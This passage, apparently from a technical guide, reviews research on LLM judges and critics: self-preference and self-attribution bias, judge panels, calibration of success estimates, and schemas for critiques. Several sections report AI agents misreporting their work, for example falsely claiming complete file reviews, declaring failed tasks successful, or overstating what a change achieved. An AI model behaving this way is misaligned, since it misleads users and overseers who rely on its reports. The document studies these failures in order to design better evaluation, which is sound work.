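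The agents made no edits when Wynter's checker reported no faults. But their instructions in those runs were to fix the reported faults, not to review the code, so the lack of edits may come from the instructions, the empty report or both.

### Scoring a critique by its correction

A correct verdict doesn't guarantee a useful critique. When Jin and Chen's models correctly rejected a buggy program, they nearly always described the symptom, such as a wrong output. But GPT-4o named the right type of bug in only 59.1% of those cases on HumanEval, and the other models ranged from 44.2% to 65.0%. GPT-4o also decided which answers matched the actual bug, so these figures depend on its judgment.

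*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in CriticBench, an older benchmark that counts a critique as good if its verdict is right. Human evaluators rated 26.0% of the critiques as low quality despite a correct verdict, which was almost a third of those with correct verdicts.

RealCritic gives a model a question and a proposed solution, asks for a critique and a corrected solution, and counts the critique as good if the corrected answer is right. This makes vague criticism less likely to score well. It also penalises invented faults, because a model can make a correct answer wrong while trying to fix it. About half of the solutions from other models were correct initially. After GPT-4o's critiques and corrections, 84.6% were correct on school mathematics, but only 30.5% on graduate-level science questions.

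The score reflects the model's ability to solve the question as well as the quality of its critique. GPT-4o could answer only 34.2% of those science questions by itself, so it may have written reasonable criticism and still failed to find the answer. A model could also ignore the proposed solution and solve the question from scratch, so Tang and colleagues adjusted the prompt and added a check to discourage this.

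A summary has no single correct answer to compare with, so Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, compared critiques by the quality of the revisions they led to. For each critique, four small models each revised the response eight times, another model scored the 32 revisions, and the researchers averaged the scores. Using several revisers makes the result less dependent on one model's skill, but the scoring model could still overlook a wrong patient number.

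### A better suggestion field

Lan and colleagues also give a good starting point for a schema. Each item in their critiques has a location, a description of the fault, a suggested revision, a type and a severity. A version for the trial summary could look like this:

```python
from typing import Literal
from pydantic import BaseModel, Field

class Suggestion(BaseModel):
    quote: str | None       # exact words from the summary
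    evidence: str | None    # exact words from the report
    problem: str
    severity: Literal["critical", "major", "minor"]
    fix: str

class Critique(BaseModel):
    suggestions: list[Suggestion]   # may be empty
    score: int = Field(ge=1, le=10)
    passed: bool
```

A good critique of the summary would then be:

```json
{
  "suggestions": [
    {
      "quote": "420 patients",
      "evidence": "enrolled 240 patients",
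      "problem": "The number of patients is wrong.",
      "severity": "critical",
      "fix": "Change 420 to 240."
    },
    {
      "quote": "for a total period of 12 weeks",
      "evidence": null,
      "problem": "The phrase is wordy.",
      "severity": "minor",
      "fix": "Write 'for 12 weeks'."
    }
  ],
  "score": 2,
  "passed": false
}
```

None of these studies tested the fields one at a time, so the case for each is mainly practical. A quotation shows the next model where to make the change. By contrast, the example prompt in OpenHands' documentation lists issues such as "Insufficient Testing (82%)", which leaves the agent to work out what needs testing. Quotations also let code reject some invented faults automatically:

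```python
def quotes_exist(s, summary, report):
    if s.quote is None and s.evidence is None:
        return False
    return ((s.quote is None or s.quote in summary) and
            (s.evidence is None or s.evidence in report))
```

Either quotation can be null, because an omission has no words in the summary and a fault of style has no evidence in the report. The check doesn't show whether the judge understood the words it quoted. If a summary correctly gives 240 patients and the report also mentions 420 people screened for the trial, a judge could quote both numbers accurately and wrongly report a mismatch.

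The severity field lets code sort the list and drop minor items, so trivial points don't crowd out important ones. The prompt should define each level by its consequences, such as "critical" for an error that would mislead readers about the trial's size or result. But severity labels offer little protection against invented faults. The faults that Jin and Chen's models invented were mostly errors of logic, which a judge would probably label critical.

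The prompt should also say that an empty list is a normal answer for good work. Pereira and colleagues' basic review prompt tells the model to return an empty list if it finds no issues. When there are faults, the list should include every place that needs a change. In one of Wynter's tests, a code change broke four calls to the same function, but the checker reported only one. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped, although it had repaired all four every time when working alone. If the summary gives 420 patients in two sentences, the critique needs a suggestion for each sentence.

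A second model call can check whether each claim is true. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested models on warnings from programs that search code for bugs without running it. The best method separated real warnings from false ones with an accuracy of 0.93 to 0.94. But when judges checked model-written feedback in Jain and colleagues' study of student programs, most caught less than a quarter of the invalid feedback. A developer should therefore test the second call on labelled suggestions before relying on it.

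Running the code, where possible, gives stronger evidence. Jin and Chen built a filter that tests both the original program and the judge's proposed fix, and overturns the judge's rejection if the original passes. On HumanEval, the filter reduced the share of correct programs that GPT-4o rejected from 70.7% to 23.2%, while the share of buggy programs it accepted rose from 0% to 1.8%. The filter used the benchmark's own tests and new ones that GPT-4o wrote. A developer who has tests this good may not need a judge to decide whether the program works.

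Checking suggestions can remove invented faults but can't add the ones the judge missed. For the trial summary, a simple program can list every number that doesn't appear in the report. It would flag 420 even if the judge suggested only a shorter sentence. It would also flag a correctly calculated percentage that the report doesn't state, and it would miss the error if 420 appeared elsewhere in the report, so its findings need checking too.

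## Choosing who grades: the same conversation, the same model or another

The developer can ask the model that wrote the trial summary to grade it, or use another model or several. Asking the original model in the same conversation costs least, because the report is already there and the service can reuse much of its earlier computation. But experiments have found clear problems with this approach.

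### Grading in the same conversation

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's rating of a piece of work depends on where the work appears in the conversation. One experiment used SWE-bench, a set of real software problems with tests that show whether a fix works. Models wrote fixes and rated how correct the fixes were on a ten-point scale. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that plausible but wrong fixes would be common.

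The model rated its patches in one of three settings. In a fresh context, the patch appeared in the user's message, with no sign of who wrote it. In a later turn, the patch appeared as the model's previous reply, and the user asked for a rating. In the same turn, the model wrote the patch and the rating in a single reply. The last column of the table shows how often a failing patch would outrank a working one.

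| Where the model rated its own patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| Later turn | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

Khullar and colleagues call this effect self-attribution bias. A judge rates the same output more favourably when the conversation presents it as the judge's own earlier work. The bias raised the ratings of wrong patches more than those of correct ones. Because this brought the two groups' ratings closer together, a higher passing threshold can't fully correct it.

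The effect depended on the model having written the patch itself. When the researchers put another model's patch in the same place in the conversation, AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a judge by pasting stored examples into its conversation could miss the problem, so the test has to use work the judge has just produced.

Telling the judge who wrote the work made little difference. In a related test, models rated the security of code in a fresh context, and the prompt named the model itself as the author, named another model or gave no author. The average ratings were typically within half a point of each other. Longer reasoning didn't consistently help either, at least for Claude Sonnet 4, the model the researchers tested with different reasoning budgets.

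An AUROC of 0.99 is unusually high for a judge of code, so the drop is better evidence than the starting level. The conversations were short, and the effect could be larger or smaller in an agent session with hundreds of steps. Still, the program can simply start a new call that contains the report, the summary and the grading instructions, but not the conversation in which the model wrote the summary.

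### What a separate evaluator changed at Anthropic

In March 2026, Rajasekaran of Anthropic described building a system of agents that design web pages and write complete applications. Agents that graded their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person would have found it obviously mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where there is no test for whether a layout looks good, but the agents also sometimes showed poor judgment on tasks with checkable results.

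Rajasekaran gave the grading to a separate agent. It opened each application in a browser, clicked through it as a user would, and graded it on several criteria, each with its own minimum. Even as a separate agent, the evaluator was too lenient in early runs. It named real problems, then argued that they were minor and approved the work. It also tended to test the obvious features and miss subtler bugs.

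To fix this, Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed the prompt. It took several rounds of this to make the grading reasonable. In the design work, examples with detailed score breakdowns also brought the evaluator closer to Rajasekaran's own preferences. Even after tuning, the evaluator missed small layout problems and bugs in features several levels deep. But Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

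This is one developer's experience, with no controlled comparison. In the main example, a single agent built a game maker whose game didn't respond to the controls, while the full system built one that worked, at more than 20 times the cost. The full system also had a planning agent that expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features, so the improvement can't be attributed to the evaluator alone. Part of the evaluator's value came from running the application, which gave it evidence that a judge reading only the code would not have.

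The benefit also depended on the model. When Rajasekaran moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the evaluator became an unnecessary expense on tasks the new model could do reliably alone, but it still helped on tasks near the limit of the model's ability.

### The same model in a fresh context

In a fresh context, the judge no longer sees that it wrote the work, but it may still favour its own style or repeat its own misunderstanding. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured how much this matters for true/false verdicts. Each of twelve models judged the outputs of all twelve, including its own, one criterion at a time.

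For each judge, the researchers took the criteria that an output had failed and counted how many the judge marked as met. This is a false pass rate for single criteria. They then compared the judge's rate on its own work with its rate on other models' work:

overestimation ratio = false pass rate on the judge's own outputs / average false pass rate on unrelated models' outputs

A judge that is equally lenient to every model gets a ratio of 1, meaning no self-preference. A ratio of 2 means the judge passes its own failures twice as often as other models' failures. The denominator leaves out models from the judge's own family, such as other Gemma models when a Gemma model is the judge, because the judge may favour those too.

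The largest ratios came from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The judge had to say whether a program would pass each of 5,685 tests, and the correct answer was determined by running the program. The table shows six of the twelve judges.

| Judge | False passes, own code | False passes, unrelated models' code | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 97% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 91% |
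| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 79% |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 65% |

GPT-5 has both the highest ratio and the highest accuracy. Its programs failed only 337 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly graded 128 of those (38%) as passes. These errors are about 0.2% of its roughly 68,000 verdicts, so they barely affect its accuracy. The ratio is high because it divides that 38% by the rate at which GPT-5 wrongly passed failed tests for unrelated models' programs, which is only 1.9%.

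Claude Haiku 4.5 also passed 38% of the tests its own code failed, but its ratio is only 1.7 because it passed many of the tests other models' code failed too. GPT-5 is therefore the more biased judge for ranking models, though both miss the same share of failures when each checks only its own code. The ratio also leaves out good work that the judge rejects. Qwen3 235B has the lowest ratio in the table, but with an accuracy of 65% it must have marked as failed more than 40% of the tests that the programs passed.

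Pombal and colleagues checked whether GPT-5's bugs were harder to find than other models' bugs by looking only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own code as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as likely to pass its own as Qwen3 235B's. These figures come from 209 and 247 tests, so they are uncertain. Two programs can also fail the same test for different reasons, one obvious and one subtle.

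Self-preference was much weaker on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. The ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two judges had a statistically significant bias. GPT-5 had the highest ratio again, but that ratio is based on seven false passes out of 32 failed instructions.

HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, has criteria that a program can't check, such as whether a reply communicates well. The reference was a majority vote of five judge models. GPT-5's false pass rate was 8.3% on its own replies and 5.4% on unrelated models' replies, a ratio of 1.54. The other judges' ratios ranged from 0.71 to 1.16. Both Llama judges and both Claude judges were below 1, meaning they had lower false pass rates on their own replies than on unrelated models' replies.

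Small differences in these rates can add up to a large difference in a benchmark score. After adjustment for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. A gap of four or five points could change which of two leading models a hospital chooses.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, also studied medical answers, but compared how different judges treated the same answer. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing who had written them. The main measure was:

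rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other judges rank an answer 3.5 on average and the model that wrote it ranks it 2, the bias is 1.5 positions. All eight judges favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a sample of 200 questions, showing the models' names reduced the average bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. Hiding the names therefore gives little protection, which fits the small effect of stated authorship that Khullar and colleagues found.

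The size of the bias is hard to compare between judges, because an answer that other judges already rank near the top can't move up much. Claude Opus 5 had a bias of only 0.97, but it ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competitors, for an average rank of about 1.04. The other judges placed that answer about second, so 0.97 was close to the largest bias it could have shown.

A judge's self-preference can also appear in its rankings but not in its scores. GPT-5.6 Terra placed its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale of 0 to 5. It was probably strict with every answer, but less strict with its own. With a fixed passing score, Terra could therefore fail more of its own answers than a lenient outside judge would, despite its self-preference.

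Ansari and colleagues have not yet compared the rankings with doctors' opinions, so GPT-5.6 Sol may sometimes have been right when it ranked its own answer three places higher than the others did on average.

### Why the studies disagree

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge chooses its own answers, but this doesn't separate bias from answer quality. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the measure can be. Judges from four model families chose between pairs of answers. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16.0 percentage points more than other families' answers, while the difference for the Yi judge was −0.4 points, so Qwen looked heavily biased and Yi looked fair.

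But Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's were the weakest. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. The Qwen and Yi judges each supported their own family's answers 7.6 points more than the other judges did.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove the effect of quality by comparing only answers that were about equally good. Twenty models answered 100 requests, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the twenty then chose between its own answer and an equal one, twice, with the order swapped:

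self-preference = share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times − baseline

The baseline is how often the model picked a particular answer both times when choosing between two other models' answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a self-preference of −22.9 points. Eight models had a positive self-preference, nine had a negative one and three were close to zero.

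Seven of the twenty models were poor judges, choosing the better answer less than 80% of the time even when the scores were at least 2.5 points apart. Four of those seven did little better than chance. Of the other thirteen, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four were biased against their own by more than 8, and three fell in between.

These results depend on the two models that decided which answers were equal, and their scores correlated at only 0.66. If they overrated Claude's answers, Claude would appear to mark itself down even when it judged correctly. Human experts agreed with 79.8% of the equal-or-unequal labels in a set of cases chosen to be close, which is reassuring but leaves room for such errors.

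The baseline also doesn't remove a judge's stylistic preferences, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The choice of which answer to count is arbitrary, so the baseline mainly reflects how often the judge makes the same choice when the order changes. A model that writes in bullet points, and rates them highly in anyone's answer, would still choose its own answers more often than the baseline and appear to favour itself.

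Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested another explanation: a model that gets a question wrong may also struggle to judge answers to it, whoever wrote them. They took questions the judge had answered badly and measured the probability that it would choose its own answer over a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's bad answer to the same question, measured again, and counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

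On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65.4%, 23.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, so some self-preference remained. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 32.9%, 4.7 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers, though without the control it too would have looked biased.

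Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after the subtraction. It was clearest in some of the larger models, especially those from the Qwen 2.5 series. The judges were all older models, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4, so the share could differ for current ones. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* concludes from this and similar work that measurement problems may explain most reported self-preference, and that the cause of the rest is still disputed.

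That 2026 paper attributes the other 90% or so to judges' uncertainty on hard questions. For a program that decides what to publish, uncertainty does as much harm as bias. A judge that accepts the incorrect figure of 420 no matter who wrote the summary would show no self-preference under the control, but the program would still publish the error. Replacing the judge with another model that makes the same mistake wouldn't help.

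The studies differ in what they hold constant, so each leaves a different alternative explanation open:

| Study | Held constant | Changed | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues | Judge and output | Place in the conversation | Little, since the judge rates the same text |
| Pombal and colleagues | Judge, and failure on the criterion | Author | Some models' mistakes are harder to spot |
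| Ansari and colleagues | Answer | Judge | The answer's own model may be right |
| Yang and colleagues | Judge and estimated quality | Author | The quality scores may be wrong, or the judge may like a style |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Judge, question and a bad answer | Author | Some bad answers are more convincing |

This helps explain why one model can look biased in one study and fair in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked itself down in the equal-quality test, had a ratio slightly below 1 on medical criteria, and passed its own failed code 1.8 times as often as failed code from unrelated models. A developer can't assume that a judge with little self-preference on one task will have little on another.

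Asking the judge to reason first does not reliably reduce self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that it reduced self-preference for some models and increased it for others, and Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes caused a slight increase. On IFEval, switching Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its default setting to low reasoning effort raised its accuracy from 84% to 92%, but also raised its overestimation ratio from 0.98 to 1.56. Part of the increase in the ratio may come from the judge making fewer errors on other models' work, which lowers the denominator.

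Yang and colleagues had more success with a structured comparison, in which the judge chose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen most often won. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in four strongly biased models, though one of them, LongCat-Flash-Chat, accounted for more than half of the reduction. The method needs two answers to compare, so it doesn't apply directly to a critique of one summary.

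### A judge from another family

A different model from the same developer is only partly independent. In the four-family test, no judge graded its own output, yet every judge still favoured its own family, by between 3.4 percentage points (Llama) and 8.4 (Gemma). On LiveCodeBench, GPT-oss-120B wrongly passed about 30% of the tests that GPT-5's programs had failed, but only 3.3% of those that unrelated models' programs had failed. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests its own programs had failed.

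Judges may favor answers from their own model family partly because the text is familiar. Awuni and colleagues measured how well each judge could predict the answers it was reading. On average, judges gave the words in same-family answers about twice the probability of those in other answers. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused it. Pombal and colleagues found that recognition mattered too. Open-weight judges had an overestimation ratio of 1.88 when they correctly identified code as their own, compared with 0.72 when they didn't.

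A judge from another family avoids these effects, but it also has to be good at the task. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed 58% of unrelated models' failed tests on average, so a developer who replaced GPT-5 with Llama to avoid self-preference would probably publish more of GPT-5's bugs. It is more useful to compare how often each available judge passes bad work and rejects good work from the model that will do the writing.

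### Panels of judges

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote, so that one judge's bias has less influence. Pombal and colleagues built a panel of five models, each from a different family. On LiveCodeBench, it reduced the overestimation ratio from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's code and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On IFEval, where there was less bias to remove, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

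The panel's results also help explain GPT-5's ratio of 20. The panel's ratio was 0.41 for Gemma 3 27B's code and 0.48 for Llama 4 Maverick's, probably because these models' bugs were easier to find and not because the panel was biased against them. GPT-5's bugs seem to have been harder for every judge to find. As a rough estimate, harder bugs account for a factor of about four in GPT-5's ratio, and GPT-5's own judging accounts for the remaining factor of about five. This split is uncertain, partly because GPT-5 also voted on the panel.

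It is better to leave the model that wrote the text off the judging panel where possible. Suppose a model passes 40% of its own bad summaries and two outside judges each pass 10% of them, with independent errors. A majority of the three would pass 8.2% of the bad summaries. If a third such outside judge replaced the model that wrote them, the majority would pass 2.8%.

The gain is usually smaller in practice because judges tend to miss the same errors, as they did with the feedback on student programs. If three judges all miss the same 10% of bad summaries, a majority vote misses them too. Pombal and colleagues also found shared errors on tests that every model's program had failed. The correct verdict was the same for all of these tests, yet the judges agreed with one another more than chance would predict.

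The panel's make-up also affects the result. In the four-family test, changing it altered 18.5% of the outcomes, compared with a panel that weighted the families equally. Many of those outcomes were probably close, since the judges reversed 55.4% of their choices when the two answers swapped places. A team that publishes a ranking should therefore report each judge's results as well as the panel's.

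A panel can't cancel out a preference that all its members share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared how models and people rated the wordiness of the same replies. The models' ratings correlated with reply length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. In the medical rankings, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 positions higher on average, slightly more than the 1.22 positions judges added for their own answers. Some longer answers may have been better, but more judges with the same preference for length wouldn't show which ones.

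Each added judge also costs another call, so a panel makes most sense for outputs where a false pass would do serious harm.

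## How closely a model's scores follow true quality

A judge from another family won't favour its own answers, but it can still be wrong. To measure how often, researchers compare its verdicts with known correct answers, people's preferences, whether a task succeeded, or another judge's scores. The same model can do well on one comparison and badly on another.

### Correct answers and human preferences

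*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. Each item has two answers to the same question, and the judge picks the better one. JudgeBench labels the objectively correct answer as the better one, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. MT-Bench uses the preferences of human experts, who could also call a tie. The table gives kappa for seven of the judges.

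| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.879 | 0.489 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.841 | 0.898 | 0.511 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.606 | 0.879 | 0.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.487 | 0.809 | 0.451 |
| GPT-4o | 0.309 | 0.745 | 0.451 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.283 | 0.769 | 0.465 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.271 | 0.679 | 0.392 |

The newest large models are far ahead on JudgeBench, where GPT-5.4's kappa is almost twice GPT-4o's. On MT-Bench, the two are nearly level, and no judge's kappa is above 0.511. One likely reason is that the experts often disagreed. Zheng and colleagues found that humans agreed with one another on 81% of MT-Bench comparisons even with ties excluded, so no judge could match all of them.

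The choice of benchmark therefore matters when picking a judge. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. JudgeBench is the better guide for a summary that might contain a wrong patient number, because the number is either right or wrong.

A judge can give consistent verdicts and still be inaccurate. Qwen 3 8B gave the most repeatable verdicts in the study, with an alpha of 0.992 across identical runs on MT-Bench, but its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.289. It favoured one answer position, choosing it about 69% of the time.

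Norman and colleagues switched off the judges' reasoning or kept it to a minimum, so the same models might do better in normal use. The newest models they tested date from early 2026.

Like Zheng and colleagues' figures, these results come from choices between two answers, so they don't transfer to a pass flag. A judge grading a single trial summary can compare it only with the report, so it can't focus on the differences between two answers.

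### How ties widen the gap between agreement and kappa

Norman and colleagues report that plain agreement on MT-Bench is 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. They write that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48. But when two raters choose between two answers and agree 85% of the time, kappa is about 0.7, as in Zheng and colleagues' result.

Ties seem to explain much of the difference. The agreement figure leaves out every comparison that the experts called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. With three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie), Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third. If agreement were still 85% with the ties included, kappa would be much higher than 0.48:

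(0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78

A kappa of 0.48 implies that the judge and the experts agree on only about 65% of all comparisons:

(0.65 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.48

By this estimate, including ties lowers the figure by about 20 points, and correcting for chance lowers it by another 17. The split is rough because the chance level is approximate. On RewardBench, whose labels have no ties, the gap averages only about 10 points, and nearly all of it comes from the correction for chance.

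Kappa is still the better figure to report. But a missed tie matters little when a program only has to pick the better of two drafts, because either draft would do. The 0.48 figure therefore understates how well the judge does that job.

### Predicting success on a task

Early results on self-grading were mixed. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and often did worse after trying. Newer models work as agents that carry out tasks in many steps, so they can now misjudge a whole task as well as a single answer.

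In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software tasks that required changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. A separate agent built on the same model then read each patch and estimated the probability that it worked. In another version, the researchers instructed this agent to look for bugs first.

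| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate | Estimate after looking for bugs | AUROC | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The estimates are much too high on average, and they barely distinguish working patches from failing ones. The first fault is poor calibration, which a developer with labelled results can correct. Estimates are well calibrated when patches rated at 70% work 70% of the time. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical adjustment reduced the average gap between stated and actual success from 42 points to 1.

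The adjustment can't correct the second fault, because it leaves the order of the patches unchanged. An agent that gave every patch a 35% chance would be perfectly calibrated for GPT-5.2-Codex but useless for deciding which patches to accept.

An AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58 is close to guessing, and far below the 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues measured when models rated patches in a fresh context. The tasks differed, and Kaddour and colleagues' patches were large enough for mistakes to go unnoticed. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 100 tasks, with a 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex of 0.46 to 0.70.

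Looking for bugs made the agents stricter. Accepting every patch with an estimate of at least 70% would have given a false pass rate of 72% with the ordinary prompt and 45% with the bug-finding prompt. But GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell about as much for working patches as for failing ones, so it got no better at telling them apart. Claude's estimates fell more for failing patches (16 points) than for working ones (8 points), but the difference was not statistically significant. The bug-finding prompt also more than doubled the cost per patch.

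Before any code existed, the agents' average estimates of success were also much too high, at 64% to 99%. These early estimates, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64, separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished patches for all three models, but the differences were not statistically significant. Estimates made during the work followed no common pattern. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, AUROC barely changed for GPT-5.2-Codex, rose from 0.49 to 0.64 for Gemini and fell from 0.62 to 0.52 for Claude. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17% over the same period. The drop was 46 points on tasks that later succeeded and 38 on those that failed, so a program that stopped work whenever confidence dropped would have abandoned many attempts that later succeeded. Self-preference doesn't explain the overconfidence, since Gemini rated GPT's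 patches even higher than its own.

Models are overconfident in other kinds of work too. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks, by an average of 24 to 66 points. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) finds that reasoning barely changes how much agents overestimate their scores, but more information about the task reduces the error. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that in simulated household tasks, models predicted the final result better as they worked, but increasingly overestimated how much they had done.

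### Claims that the work is done

An agent often has to give a yes or no. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents write programs that control a simulated two-armed robot. An agent ends its attempt by calling a function with a written report and a true/false field named `success_claim`, which is close to a pass flag on its own work. A hidden program checks whether the robot did the task. The table covers 75 attempts for each combination of model and agent software.

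| Agent | Successes claimed as success | Failures reported as failure | Failures claimed as success | Failures with no claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 54 of 55 | 14 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5, benchmark's own software | 36 of 37 | 14 of 38 | 13 of 38 | 11 of 38 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 30 of 34 | 12 of 41 | 11 of 41 | 18 of 41 |

The missing claims come from attempts that reached a limit on time or tool calls, so they aren't errors of judgment. Among failed attempts that did include a claim, GPT-6 Astra has a true negative rate of 0.82, while Claude Opus 5 has a rate of 0.52 with each of the two kinds of software it ran with. The counts are small, and Astra ran with different software, so the difference may not be entirely due to the model. Still, Astra's result shows that a current agent can recognise most of its own failures on some tasks.

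More capable agents don't always give better self-reports. *CURA* (2026) compares two computer-use agents on the same 361 tasks. The stronger agent, qwen3.7-plus, solved 290 tasks (80.3%) and never reported a failure. It claimed success 331 times, and 80.7% of those claims were true. Because that is almost the same as its overall success rate, users could learn almost nothing from its claims about whether a given task had succeeded.

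The weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, solved only 31.3% of the tasks but reported failure 142 times. When it claimed success, it was right 44.9% of the time. The stronger agent's success claims are more likely to be true, but only because it solves more tasks. The weaker agent's reports better distinguish its successes from its failures.

*CURA* suggests that the stronger agent's greater capability stopped it from reporting trouble. Its comparison of two models can't establish this, because they also come from different lines of training. In Lyu and colleagues' test, the most capable agent was also the best at reporting failure.

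Agents do worse in misleading environments. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes web tasks that researchers altered to make them harder. Four of six text-based agents declared nearly every run finished, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a fake success message and stopped without checking the order's status. Because the tasks were deliberately difficult, these rates don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use.

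An agent's report can also be wrong about what the agent did, which is easier to check than the quality of the result. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared their reports with logs of what they had read. The agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs. They falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention that the review was incomplete.

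The test was lenient, since reading one distinctive line counted as opening a file, and all the files fitted in the models' context. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. A program can prevent these false claims by taking the list of files from the log instead of asking the agent.

Logs are less help when an agent does the work it reports but misjudges its effect. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the false claims overstate what the work achieved. In one case, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see every finding. The search page still requested 100 results, so the new default had no effect, but only a test of the page would have revealed this.

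### Predicting another judge's score

Some researchers train models to predict a judge's grade, so that a program can call the judge less often. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to predict, before answering a question, whether a judge would grade the answer great, ok or bad. A small model could then pass a question to a larger one when it predicted a bad grade. Larger models, particularly those that reason first, often predicted well, but smaller ones typically did no better than guessing.

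Two remedies helped the small models. The first was a "report card" in the prompt that listed the grade the model most often received on each of the five datasets in the test. This improved accuracy by up to 55%, averaged across datasets. The second was training the model on past grades, which improved accuracy by up to 52%.

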